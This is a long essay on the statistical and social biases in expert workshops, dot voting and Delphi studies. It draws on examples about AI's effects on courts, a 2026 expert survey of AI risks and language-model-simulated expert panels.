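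In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that no rule for picking a winner fully prevents tactical voting when people rank three or more options and any of them could win, unless one person decides the outcome.

It's hard to say how often this happens in workshops. McKenzie and colleagues used their marked dots to see how often people voted for their own ideas, and found shares of 19%, 24% and 27% in three workshops. They call these shares relatively small and conclude that self-voting doesn't dominate the process. But if 18 people had each written the same number of notes and ignored who wrote what, only about 6% of a person's dots would land on their own notes. The researchers tracked only three to five people per workshop, though, and voting for your own idea needn't be tactical, since people usually write down what they already believe is important.

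In time-lapse photographs of the same workshops, votes for the most popular notes often rose quickly and then levelled off. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect another tactic, in which participants realised that these notes would be discussed anyway and saved their dots for others. If so, the final count understates support for the leading notes, and the gaps between them are even less meaningful than they seem.

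### How much of the order is luck

Suppose 46 people vote and 30% choose a given item. If they were a random sample of a much larger group of experts, the standard error of that share would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 46), or about 7 percentage points. A 95% range for support among all the experts would be roughly 17% to 43%.

Differences between items are also uncertain. If 46 experts have one vote each, and one item gets 14 votes while another gets 10, the gap is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points. A second sample of 46 experts could easily reverse the order.

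Chance matters more in a long list, because some items will get unusually many or few votes by luck. If ten items have exactly equal support among experts and 46 people choose three each, the average item would get about 14 votes, but the top item would typically get about 19 and the bottom one about 9. A report that ranked these items would appear to show that the top item had twice the support of the bottom one.

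Sampling error doesn't matter if the ranking describes only the people in the room. If a report treats them as representing experts in general, the standard error understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the chance variation from random sampling. If an organiser mostly invites people who already worry about fake recordings, a workshop of 460 would have a standard error of only 2 points but would be just as unrepresentative as a smaller workshop invited the same way.

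### When a rough shortlist is enough

Facilitators can fairly reply that most of them use votes to choose which of 80 or so sticky notes to discuss in the rest of an afternoon, not to measure expert opinion precisely. In the Government Office for Science's worksheet on driving forces, for example, each small group marks the three to five drivers it considers most important, and the facilitator records every marked driver without ranking them. The Institute for Manufacturing suggests a second vote among only the strongest contenders.

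A shortlist can be quite reliable even when the order of the items on it isn't. Suppose 46 people have five dots each and must put them on different items from a list of 26. Among experts in general, each of eight items has 40% support and each of the other 18 has 10%. If the facilitator keeps every item with at least 12 votes, each of the eight strong items has only about a 2% chance of being dropped, and weak items are almost never kept. The order of the eight is due to chance, but that does no harm if the group will discuss all of them.

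This works because a wide gap separates the strong items from the weak ones. If support declined smoothly from 40% to 10%, the items near the cut would get in or miss out largely by chance. An organiser who finds three items within a vote or two of the line can keep them all.

The shortlist also needs a suitable voting rule. If the twelve people in the example had one dot each to shortlist two items for discussion, they would choose A and B and drop C, which beats each of them head-to-head. Giving each person several dots makes this less likely, because an item can make the shortlist on second choices. But an item that only one specialist understands may get a single dot under any of these rules, so facilitators might reasonably let each participant restore one item that missed the cut.

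## How discussion, status and facilitation move the votes

A counting rule combines the votes people cast, but those votes depend on who came to the workshop, what they had read, who spoke before the vote and whether participants could see each other's dots. Each can favour one item over another without anyone intending it.

### Who accepts the invitation

Workshop reports often list the people who attended but not those who declined, which can hide a large bias. Suppose the organisers of the courts workshop invite 50 people, half of whom are worried about AI in the courts. If 60% of the worried people accept, because the subject seems urgent to them, and only 20% of the others do, the workshop will have 15 worried participants and 5 unworried ones. Worried people will then have three-quarters of the votes, although they were only half of those invited.

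Publishing the number of refusals from each profession would help a little. Putting two or three of the workshop's questions in the invitation would help more. Some people who can't spare two days for the workshop will still answer a few questions, and the organisers could then compare their answers with the participants'.

Inviting the leading specialists brings in a different bias. In 2004 Gunther Tichy analysed a large Austrian Delphi study of future technologies and found that the people with the most expertise in a field tended to be the most optimistic about it. Tichy thought this was because they were personally involved in the work and underestimated how hard it is to get a technology into use. In 2011 Philipp Ecken, Tobias Gnatzy and Heiko von der Gracht reported a related problem in Delphi studies, where participants gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable.

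Neither finding proves the specialists wrong, since they may be optimistic because they know about progress that others haven't heard of. Desirability and probability may also be linked because people come to like what they think is inevitable. And optimism about the technology doesn't necessarily lead people to vote for its pleasant implications. A researcher who expects AI to draft most rulings within five years may therefore consider corrupted rulings more important than anyone else does.

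Organisers can exclude people with a stake in the subject, as the Centre for Future Generations did with people tied to industry. This reduces wishful thinking and self-interest, but it also excludes many of the people who know what the newest systems can do. I would usually invite them and publish the votes broken down by profession.

### The briefing and the order of the list

If the briefing for the courts workshop contains three articles about fake recordings, participants will probably arrive already thinking about fake recordings. Examples have a similar effect. A facilitator who introduces the task with "for instance, AI might invent a precedent" is likely to get several notes about invented precedents, and people may then take the number of notes as a sign of how much the group cares about the issue. An example from another subject, such as the effects of the washing machine, shows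 people the format without suggesting an answer.

The order of the merged list also matters, because people tend to pay more attention to items near the top. Scoring 25 items for both importance and surprise takes 50 ratings, and by the fortieth a tired participant may be giving everything a 5. Giving each participant the list in a different random order spreads the effect of fatigue evenly over the items, though it doesn't prevent fatigue. If the items are on a wall of sticky notes, someone who starts at the left with five dots may use them all before reaching the right-hand end, so the facilitator can ask people to start in different places.

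### Discussion favours what everyone already knows

A workshop brings different professions together to pool what they know, but facts that only one person knows are the least likely to come up. If each person at a table of six has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them has a 20% chance of coming up, and a fact known to all six has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶).

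Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups can make much worse decisions when information is divided among their members. They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full information. When every student had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student saw only some of that candidate's good points, 18% did, although the members of each group together still had all the information.

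Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes an example in which candidate A has six good points and three bad ones, and candidate B has three good points and six bad ones. All three members of a panel know A's bad points and B's good points. Each also knows two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones that the others don't. So each member sees two good points and three bad ones for A, but three good and two bad for B. All three prefer B, and if they compare only their conclusions, they will agree on the wrong candidate.

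Lu and colleagues later combined 65 such studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer, but a greater proportion of what they discussed was information everyone already had.

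The figure of eight is too high as a measure of the damage discussion does. Members who have all the information can find the best option before anyone speaks, so the comparison partly measures the advantage of being well informed. The experimenters also arranged the facts to mislead each member, and it's hard to say how often facts are spread that way by chance.

It could easily happen in the courts workshop, though. Perhaps an AI researcher knows that most courts are buying the same model, a civil servant knows that courts are scrapping their paper records, and a judge knows how short the deadline for appeals is. Together these facts make "one faulty AI system corrupts thousands of rulings" much more serious than any of the three thinks. Meanwhile everyone has read about fake recordings, so the group talks about those. *Making better decisions in groups* describes a similar case, in which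 a grant panel of mixed specialists concentrates on an applicant's track record because all of them can judge it. A facilitator can counter this by asking each person in turn what they know about an item that the others probably don't.

### Seeing other people's answers

Discussion also tells people what the others think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied this in a simple experiment, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the correct one. Between answers, the students saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the last two.

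When students could see other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The students did become more confident. To see how this can happen, take three people who estimate how many months a court case will last, when the true answer is 8:

| | Estimates | Average individual error (squared) | Variance of the estimates | Error of the group average (squared) |
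|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the others' answers | 2, 6, 10 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 4 |
| After | 5, 6, 7 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 4 |

The last column always equals the first error minus the variance. The individuals have improved a lot on average, but the group average is still 6. An outsider who sees only the second row would probably think the group had mostly settled the question, although the true answer now lies outside the range of its estimates.

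Other researchers suspected that the problem was showing people only numbers. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) let students discuss each question in an online chat for 90 seconds, in groups of 8 to 10. Afterwards the students' estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve significantly on any. But these results measure individuals' errors, which can shrink without the group average changing, as in the table.

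*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence in favour of discussion, because it measured the averages too. A live audience of 5,180 people first answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and finally everyone answered all eight again alone. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. On questions that people hadn't discussed, the second individual answers were less than 3% better than the first, so a second try doesn't explain the gain.

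In a laboratory follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and they gave much lower scores to averaging their estimates. That makes sense for estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower. If one person thinks it is about as tall as a hundred-storey building, another can supply the height of a storey, and the rest can see that the reasoning works.

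In Navajas and colleagues' experiment, a single group's answer was no better than the average of five people who hadn't talked, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion gave an advantage only when the researchers averaged at least three separate groups. A workshop where everyone talks in one room is a single group, so this experiment gives little reason to expect its collective answer to beat a private poll of the same people.

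### Senior voices

The effect of influence also depends on who has it. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, put people into online networks of 40 and had them estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, and each person saw the average answer of four neighbours. The error of the group average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. People who were already accurate changed their answers less, so the others gradually moved towards them.

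In the other networks, one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone else, and the others saw only that person's answer. The error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that ordinary discussion resembles this second kind of network, because talkative or persuasive people gain extra influence. Whether that helps depends on the group's first estimates. Suppose five people estimate the percentage of rulings AI will draft in 2040, and answer 10, 20, 20, 20 and 80, which average 30. If the right answer is 20, four of the five would pull the average in the right direction, so a discussion dominated by a random member would probably help. If the right answer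 is 50, only the person who said 80 would pull the average in the right direction.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that unequal influence tended to help when a few people's first estimates were far too high, and to hurt otherwise. This is a point against letting anyone dominate a workshop, because a rating on a scale from 1 to 10 can't be a thousand times too high, so a dominant participant has less to correct.

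None of these experiments included rank. People in the networks of 40 didn't know that one person was central, and had no reason to please that person. In the courts workshop, a lawyer who will appear before one of the judges next month has a reason not to call that judge's favourite item trivial. A judge's seniority may also be good evidence that she knows about appeals but no evidence that she knows about software. The facilitator can easily ask senior people to speak last. The facilitator can also collect a first vote before anyone speaks and publish it beside the final one, so readers can see how much the discussion changed people's votes.

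### What changes when there is no right answer

All of these estimation experiments had a correct number, and in most of them the researchers paid people for getting near it. Both conditions matter to the good results. An accurate person can hold out against the others because she knows something about the answer, and a good argument about the height of a tower is fairly easy to recognise.

The question "How important is it that judges can no longer trust recordings?" has no correct numerical answer, even in hindsight. People may hold out against the group because they know more, but also because they are stubborn or want funding for their subject. If the group converges, nobody can tell whether its answer is true. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is stronger for opinions than for facts. They didn't test this, but it seems plausible, since someone with no fact to rely on has less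 reason to resist.

Still, many votes depend partly on facts. A judge may rate the importance of fake recordings at 9 because she thinks no software can detect them, then lower her rating to 6 when a researcher explains how detection works. Correcting her belief improves her vote, even though there is no correct importance rating. So discussion is probably most useful when people talk about what would happen and how, and least useful when they just tell each other their scores.

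### Groups that move apart

Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made people within a group more alike and the groups more different from each other. They connect this with *group polarization*, the tendency of groups to end up with a more extreme position than their members' initial average. It occurs with attitudes as well as factual questions. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who already liked Charles de Gaulle and disliked Americans came to like him more and Americans less after discussing them.

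Groups can also move apart simply because each one adopts the view of its most persuasive member. The average of five independent opinions has a fifth of the variance of a single opinion, so if groups of five do this, their views will differ more than their initial averages did, even though nobody has become more extreme than their group's most persuasive member already was.

The seating plan can affect the ranking. Suppose the judges sit together and rate fake recordings 7 on average before the discussion and 9 after it, while the AI researchers at the next table go from 4 to 2. The report might then describe a deep split between the professions, although much of it developed during the discussion. If only the judges had come, the report might have described a strong consensus. Mixing the professions at each table makes this less likely, and comparing several tables' votes gives a rough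 idea of how much the result depends on who talked to whom.

### The facilitator

Facilitators influence the vote even if they never express an opinion, because they shorten participants' notes to fit on cards. "Clerks paste the AI's mistakes into rulings without reading them" could become "Careless clerks" or "AI corrupts court records". Both are fair summaries, but they would attract different voters. As with merging, it helps to keep the original notes and check the new wording with the people who wrote them.

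Timekeeping is a less visible influence. An hour for 25 items allows 2.4 minutes each, but if the first five take six minutes each, the other 20 get 90 seconds each. Participants will know more about the first five, including reasons to care about them, and will find them easier to imagine. In the experiments described earlier, events that were easier to imagine tended to seem more likely. The facilitator also decides whom to call on first and when to move on from an objection.

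A well-meant summary just before a vote can also sway the result. A facilitator who says "I think we're mostly agreed that evidence is the big one" is telling people what the average opinion is, or what the facilitator believes it is. Lorenz and colleagues found that the truth ended up further from the middle of the group's answers when students saw only the average than when they saw everyone's answers. A facilitator who wants to sum up would do better to list the disagreements.

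None of the experiments in this section varied the facilitator, so we can only guess how large these effects are. Participants could be randomly split between two facilitators running the same workshop and the rankings compared, but that doubles the cost. A cheaper precaution is to choose a facilitator who has no stake in the result and to record how long the group discusses each item. If the five items discussed longest also ranked highest, readers have reason to doubt the ranking, though the group may have discussed those items longest because they were the most important.

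### Dots that later voters can see

People who vote late can see where the early dots went on the wall. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons they might follow the earlier votes: they may assume the others know something, or they may feel uncomfortable going against the crowd.

Even a mild tendency to follow earlier votes can make a large difference to the result. Suppose 20 people vote one after another between two equally popular items. If they vote independently, the winner will get about 12 votes on average and the loser about 8. If each person has a 30% chance of voting for whichever item is ahead, and otherwise votes independently, the average result is about 14 to 6. The group then appears to have a clear preference, even though either item was equally likely to win.

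Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

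In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across the songs than among people who couldn't see the counts. Which songs became hits also varied more from one world to another. The best songs, judging by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The inequality and the variation between worlds were both greater in a second experiment, where the page listed the songs in order of popularity. A workshop runs only once, so nobody can see whether the item ranked third might have come fifteenth in another run.

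A false early vote count can also make an option popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people false download counts that reversed the songs' real order of popularity, and most songs' false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered. Dot votes often last about ten minutes, which leaves little time for a good option to recover.

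The experiment in *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) is closer to dot voting in one respect, because people were judging written statements. The researchers worked with a news site where readers vote comments up or down, and randomly altered the ratings of some comments. MIT News gives the total as 101,281 comments over five months. Raising a comment's rating at the start made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for it and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Lowering the rating had no lasting effect overall, because other readers corrected it. Taylor (2013), in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that the raised ratings didn't seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

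The asymmetry is a problem for dot voting because participants can only vote in favour, so they cannot vote against an item that got too many early dots. The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics or IT. A list of AI's implications for the courts could plausibly belong with either group.

Songs and comments also differ from dots because a participant with five dots has to ration them, whereas downloading one song didn't stop anyone from downloading another. Rationing may reduce herding, or even reverse it if, as McKenzie and colleagues suspected, people avoid items that already look sure to be chosen. But their time-lapse photographs fit herding about as well, since the levelling-off could just mean that people had run out of dots.

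These studies don't settle whether visible dots distort a vote on AI's implications, but organisers could find out with fairly little effort by copying the news-site experiment. Before the vote, the facilitator adds one dot to each of a random half of the items, and afterwards subtracts those dots and tells the participants. If the chosen items still get more dots than the others on average over ten or so workshops, early dots attract later ones. Organisers who don't want to wait for the answer can have people vote privately.

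## Private ballots and anonymous rounds

Hiding the votes stops people from copying each other's dots, but they may already have heard a judge argue for her favourite item before they vote. Two older methods keep participants apart for more of the process. In the nominal group technique, they meet but write down their ideas and vote in private. In a Delphi study, they usually don't meet, and they answer a questionnaire several times without knowing who gave which answers.

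### The nominal group technique

Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the technique around 1970. In the courts workshop it would take about two hours:

1. Everyone writes down implications in silence for ten minutes. Nobody has to wait for a turn, and a junior lawyer can't take her cue from a judge.
2. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and the facilitator writes it up in that person's words. They keep going round until the ideas run out. Nobody comments yet, so shy people get as many turns as talkative ones, and a frown from across the table can't kill an idea.
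3. The group discusses every item for 30 to 45 minutes in total. People can ask what an item means and argue about it, but they can't remove it. The facilitator keeps the discussion moving so that the first few items don't use up the time.
4. Everyone ranks the items privately and the facilitator adds up the ranks. The lawyer can put the judge's favourite last without the judge finding out.

Groups that need a number use a shorter version called estimate-talk-estimate. Each person writes down an estimate, the group discusses the estimates, and each person writes down a new one. The group's answer is the average or median of the final estimates.

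Participants in the nominal group technique discuss their ideas, unlike the "nominal groups" in the brainstorming experiments, whose members never spoke to each other. This discussion is the technique's weak point. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, warn that it may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent people. A private ballot protects participants who still disagree with the judge, but it can't correct the votes of those the judge has persuaded with a bad argument.

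### The Delphi study

Researchers at RAND, where Herman Kahn wrote his first scenarios, designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than a meeting would produce. Rowe and Wright list four features that define it:

| Feature | What happens | Problem it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Panellists fill in questionnaires privately | Deference to senior or dogmatic people, and pressure from the majority |
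| Repeated rounds | Panellists can change their answers | Reluctance to back down in public |
| Controlled feedback | The facilitator sends everyone a summary of all the answers | Talkative people being the only ones heard |
| Statistical aggregation | The result is the mean or median of the final answers | Pressure to settle on one answer that everybody accepts |

In the first round of the classic version, panellists name whatever issues they consider important, and the facilitator merges these into a questionnaire. Once they have answered it, the facilitator sends them the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters. Anyone whose answer falls in those outer quarters may have to explain it anonymously. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

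Many organisers skip the open round and write the questions themselves, and some send back only averages. Rowe and Wright recommend sending everyone's reasons too, because people can give the same number for different reasons. They suggest 5 to 20 experts from varied fields and usually three rounds, though they admit the evidence on both is thin.

Anonymity doesn't remove every social pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panellists may treat another panellist's confidence as a sign of status, even though it is a poor guide to expertise. Panellists can also still see what the majority thinks. The facilitator keeps a lot of influence too, because they merge the issues and summarise the comments out of the panel's sight.

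### Do these formats give better answers?

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining opinions. Delphi beat the simple average of judgments from people who never interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured methods, such as the nominal group technique.

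This count gives small and large wins the same weight. If the methods were equally good and each untied study were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 out of 14 less than 1% of the time, but at least five out of six about 11% of the time. The result against meetings is therefore much weaker. It became weaker still when Graefe and Armstrong (2010) corrected the count in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropping two papers that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions. That left three wins, one loss and two ties.

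Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison with 227 students in 44 groups, mostly of four to six people. The students answered ten factual questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. Some groups held an ordinary meeting, others used estimate-talk-estimate, and others did a two-round Delphi with comments. The rest used a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to the right answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate.

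| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal group technique | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

Eight specialists had predicted roughly this order, except that they put markets second. But the overall differences between the four methods weren't statistically significant. Only Delphi did significantly better than averaging the estimates people made before they interacted, and the gain was modest.

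Graefe and Armstrong point out that the experiment's conditions also favored meetings. No participant had authority over the others, and nobody was likely to have special knowledge that the others lacked. Delphi is designed to stop people deferring to a judge, so it can't show much benefit among students of equal rank. The results are consistent with Delphi helping more in a real workshop, but they don't demonstrate it.

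Participants liked the nominal group technique best on nearly every measure, and meetings generally came second. Delphi panellists reported the most disagreement but the most confidence in their group's answers, while people in meetings reported the least confidence. An organiser who chooses a format by how much participants enjoyed it will probably choose one where they talk to each other, but enjoyment isn't evidence of accuracy.

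### Why answers converge

Delphi panellists' answers generally move closer together from round to round, and reports often present this as growing consensus. In the 1970s, Harold Sackman argued in *Delphi Critique* that the method's consensus came from group suggestion. He could be right about some studies and wrong about others, because answers converge for several reasons.

Suppose a judge rates the importance of fake recordings 9 in the first round and 7 in the second. She may have learned something from a researcher's comment about detection software. She may have conformed after seeing that the median was 6. Or she may have changed her mind after thinking about it for another month. The group's answers can also converge without anyone changing their mind, if the people who disagreed stop replying.

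When agreement rises between rounds, dropout is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose 20 panellists rate an item from 1 to 5, and the organisers declare consensus when at least 90% of ratings are within one point of the median. Twelve people choose 4, three choose 5 and five choose 1. The median is 4, and only 75% of ratings are within one point of it. If four of the five dissenters leave before the next round and everyone else repeats their answer, the figure rises to 94% and the item passes. Organisers can check for this by recalculating the first-round figure using only the people who finished.

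Organizers can measure the effect of second thoughts by asking a random part of the panel to answer again without feedback. In some studies that did this, the people without feedback did as well as the Delphi groups or better. But most of these studies gave the Delphi groups only averages as feedback, so they provide little evidence about a Delphi in which participants explain their answers.

Learning and conformity are harder to separate, but Rowe and Wright did so fairly well in a 1996 experiment. Some panellists got no feedback between rounds, some got averages and some got other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The others made bigger changes that didn't tend to improve accuracy. A Delphi study that sends out only averages can therefore make panellists converge a lot without learning much.

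Expertise seems to matter too. In a 1971 study, naval personnel and staff at a computing company became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field, and less accurate on questions outside it. Many members of a panel on AI and the courts will be outside their field on any given item. Organisers could include a few factual questions with known answers, such as how many cases a court heard last year, to check whether the panel's answers become more accurate or merely converge.

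Researchers can also ask participants why they changed their answers. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* (2020) analysed 2,298 reasons that participants gave for changing their scores in three Delphi surveys for health research. The most common was having had time to reflect (482), followed by considering other people's points of view (424). Seeing others' scores was the reason in 291 cases, about 13% of the total. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice that they are conforming, and few like to admit it.

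More rounds don't always improve accuracy. In one study, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. In another, it rose until the fourth and then leveled off. Rowe and Wright advise stopping when answers are stable, even if they are still far apart. If two experts disagree for good reasons, extra rounds can only pressure one of them to give in.

### 272 experts on 24 AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a three-round Delphi study to compare 24 risks, from toxic content to AI pursuing its own goals. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

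Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people who were listed in a database or nominated by participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than experts in general. The same could be true of the 20% who accepted an invitation.

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all three. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the ratings, each other's comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments. At least some of them argued back, including one who dismissed other panellists' explanation of biased AI as "a mere hand-waving argument".

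The main text doesn't compare the rounds with each other, or the people who dropped out with those who stayed, so it's hard to tell how much the experts learned or conformed. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time on a very long questionnaire but made keeping an old answer the easiest choice. Stable answers are therefore weaker evidence of settled opinions. The data are public, so anyone could run the dropout check described above.

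#### The chance of catastrophe

For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that it might cause between 2025 and 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

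Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
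| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The definition of catastrophe covers very different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an expert could expect a "catastrophe" without expecting anything like a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the harms already cost more than that every year. But a harm that costs $20 billion a year reaches $100 billion in five years, so an expert who added up the years could count it as catastrophic even if it never got worse.

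Different people also rated different risks. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a difference between two risks' scores may partly reflect differences between the specialists who rated them. The top five averages are only 0.05 points apart, so their order means very little.

Even with 18 risks of at least 10%, disaster may be far from certain, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. With exactly a 10% chance of each catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. Splitting AI risk into 24 parts may also have raised the individual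 figures, as splitting Canada's future into smaller scenarios did in Tetlock's exercise.

They say that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The headline of MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes this less clear by saying that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability, although the text below it attributes the figure to experts.

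Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for an event that kills more than 800 million people. The Delphi threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion, so both sets of numbers could be right. Saeri and colleagues also call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". A 2% chance and a 20% chance would meet that loose standard, though a government might respond to them very differently.

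#### Where the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, so none of those probabilities is a consensus. They required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They also required a minimum share to be exactly on the median, given as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement.

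By this standard, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), such as for AI users facing centralised power, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. Some of this difference comes from the rule. A median of 5 means that more than half the answers are 5, which automatically meets the supplement's second condition. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, since most people could have chosen 2 or 4.

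On the chance of catastrophe, the experts differed sharply, and reading each other's reasons didn't resolve it. They were also far apart when the researchers asked everyone, whatever their speciality, to pick up to three risks that concerned them most:

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
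| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had each picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen any given risk. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, got about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out. A report could truthfully call it the experts' top concern, and many readers would wrongly assume that most of them had chosen it.

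Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and unsafe use, ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that were prominent outside their own field, or cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture well. Another possibility is that the phrase "most concerned" led people to think about harm they expect to see, while the severity average gives extra weight to unlikely disasters. For example, someone could be nearly sure that millions of people will depend too much on chatbots and still think it very unlikely that a million will die as a result.

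### Panels run on one language model

A Delphi study with hundreds of experts takes months, and some researchers now simulate the experts. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate five experts on Germany's energy transition, with specialities such as regulation, technology and public behaviour. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly, but still required them to reach one consensus on every item.

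The simulated panel chose 15 factors, gave each three possible states, and scored how far each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another. This required 1,890 scores (15 × 14 × 9), far more than a human workshop could discuss properly. The researchers kept transcripts of over 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score. Few human workshops leave a comparable record, and objections often go unrecorded.

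But the agreement of these five experts is very weak evidence that they are right. Five people who reach the same answer separately may have different information and make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. In the simulation, one model writes all five parts from the same training. If it is wrong about the price of hydrogen, the technology expert will probably make the mistake and the regulation expert will probably fail to notice. The experts also respond to what the model has already written for the others, and the instructions require them to agree.

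Under a standard formula, if *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. Five people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent experts. Five simulated experts with a correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to 1.2, and a hundred of them to only 1.25. These correlations are made up and the real ones may differ, but having the same model play more characters improves accuracy little if its errors are highly correlated.

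Repeating the simulation doesn't solve this either. A hundred runs that give the same answer show that the model is consistent, but it would also be consistent if it had learned a common misconception. Ross and Ross use the panel's stated confidence to set how much each score varies in their later calculations, but that confidence has the same weakness. If the model is too confident throughout, the resulting scenarios will look more robust than they should.

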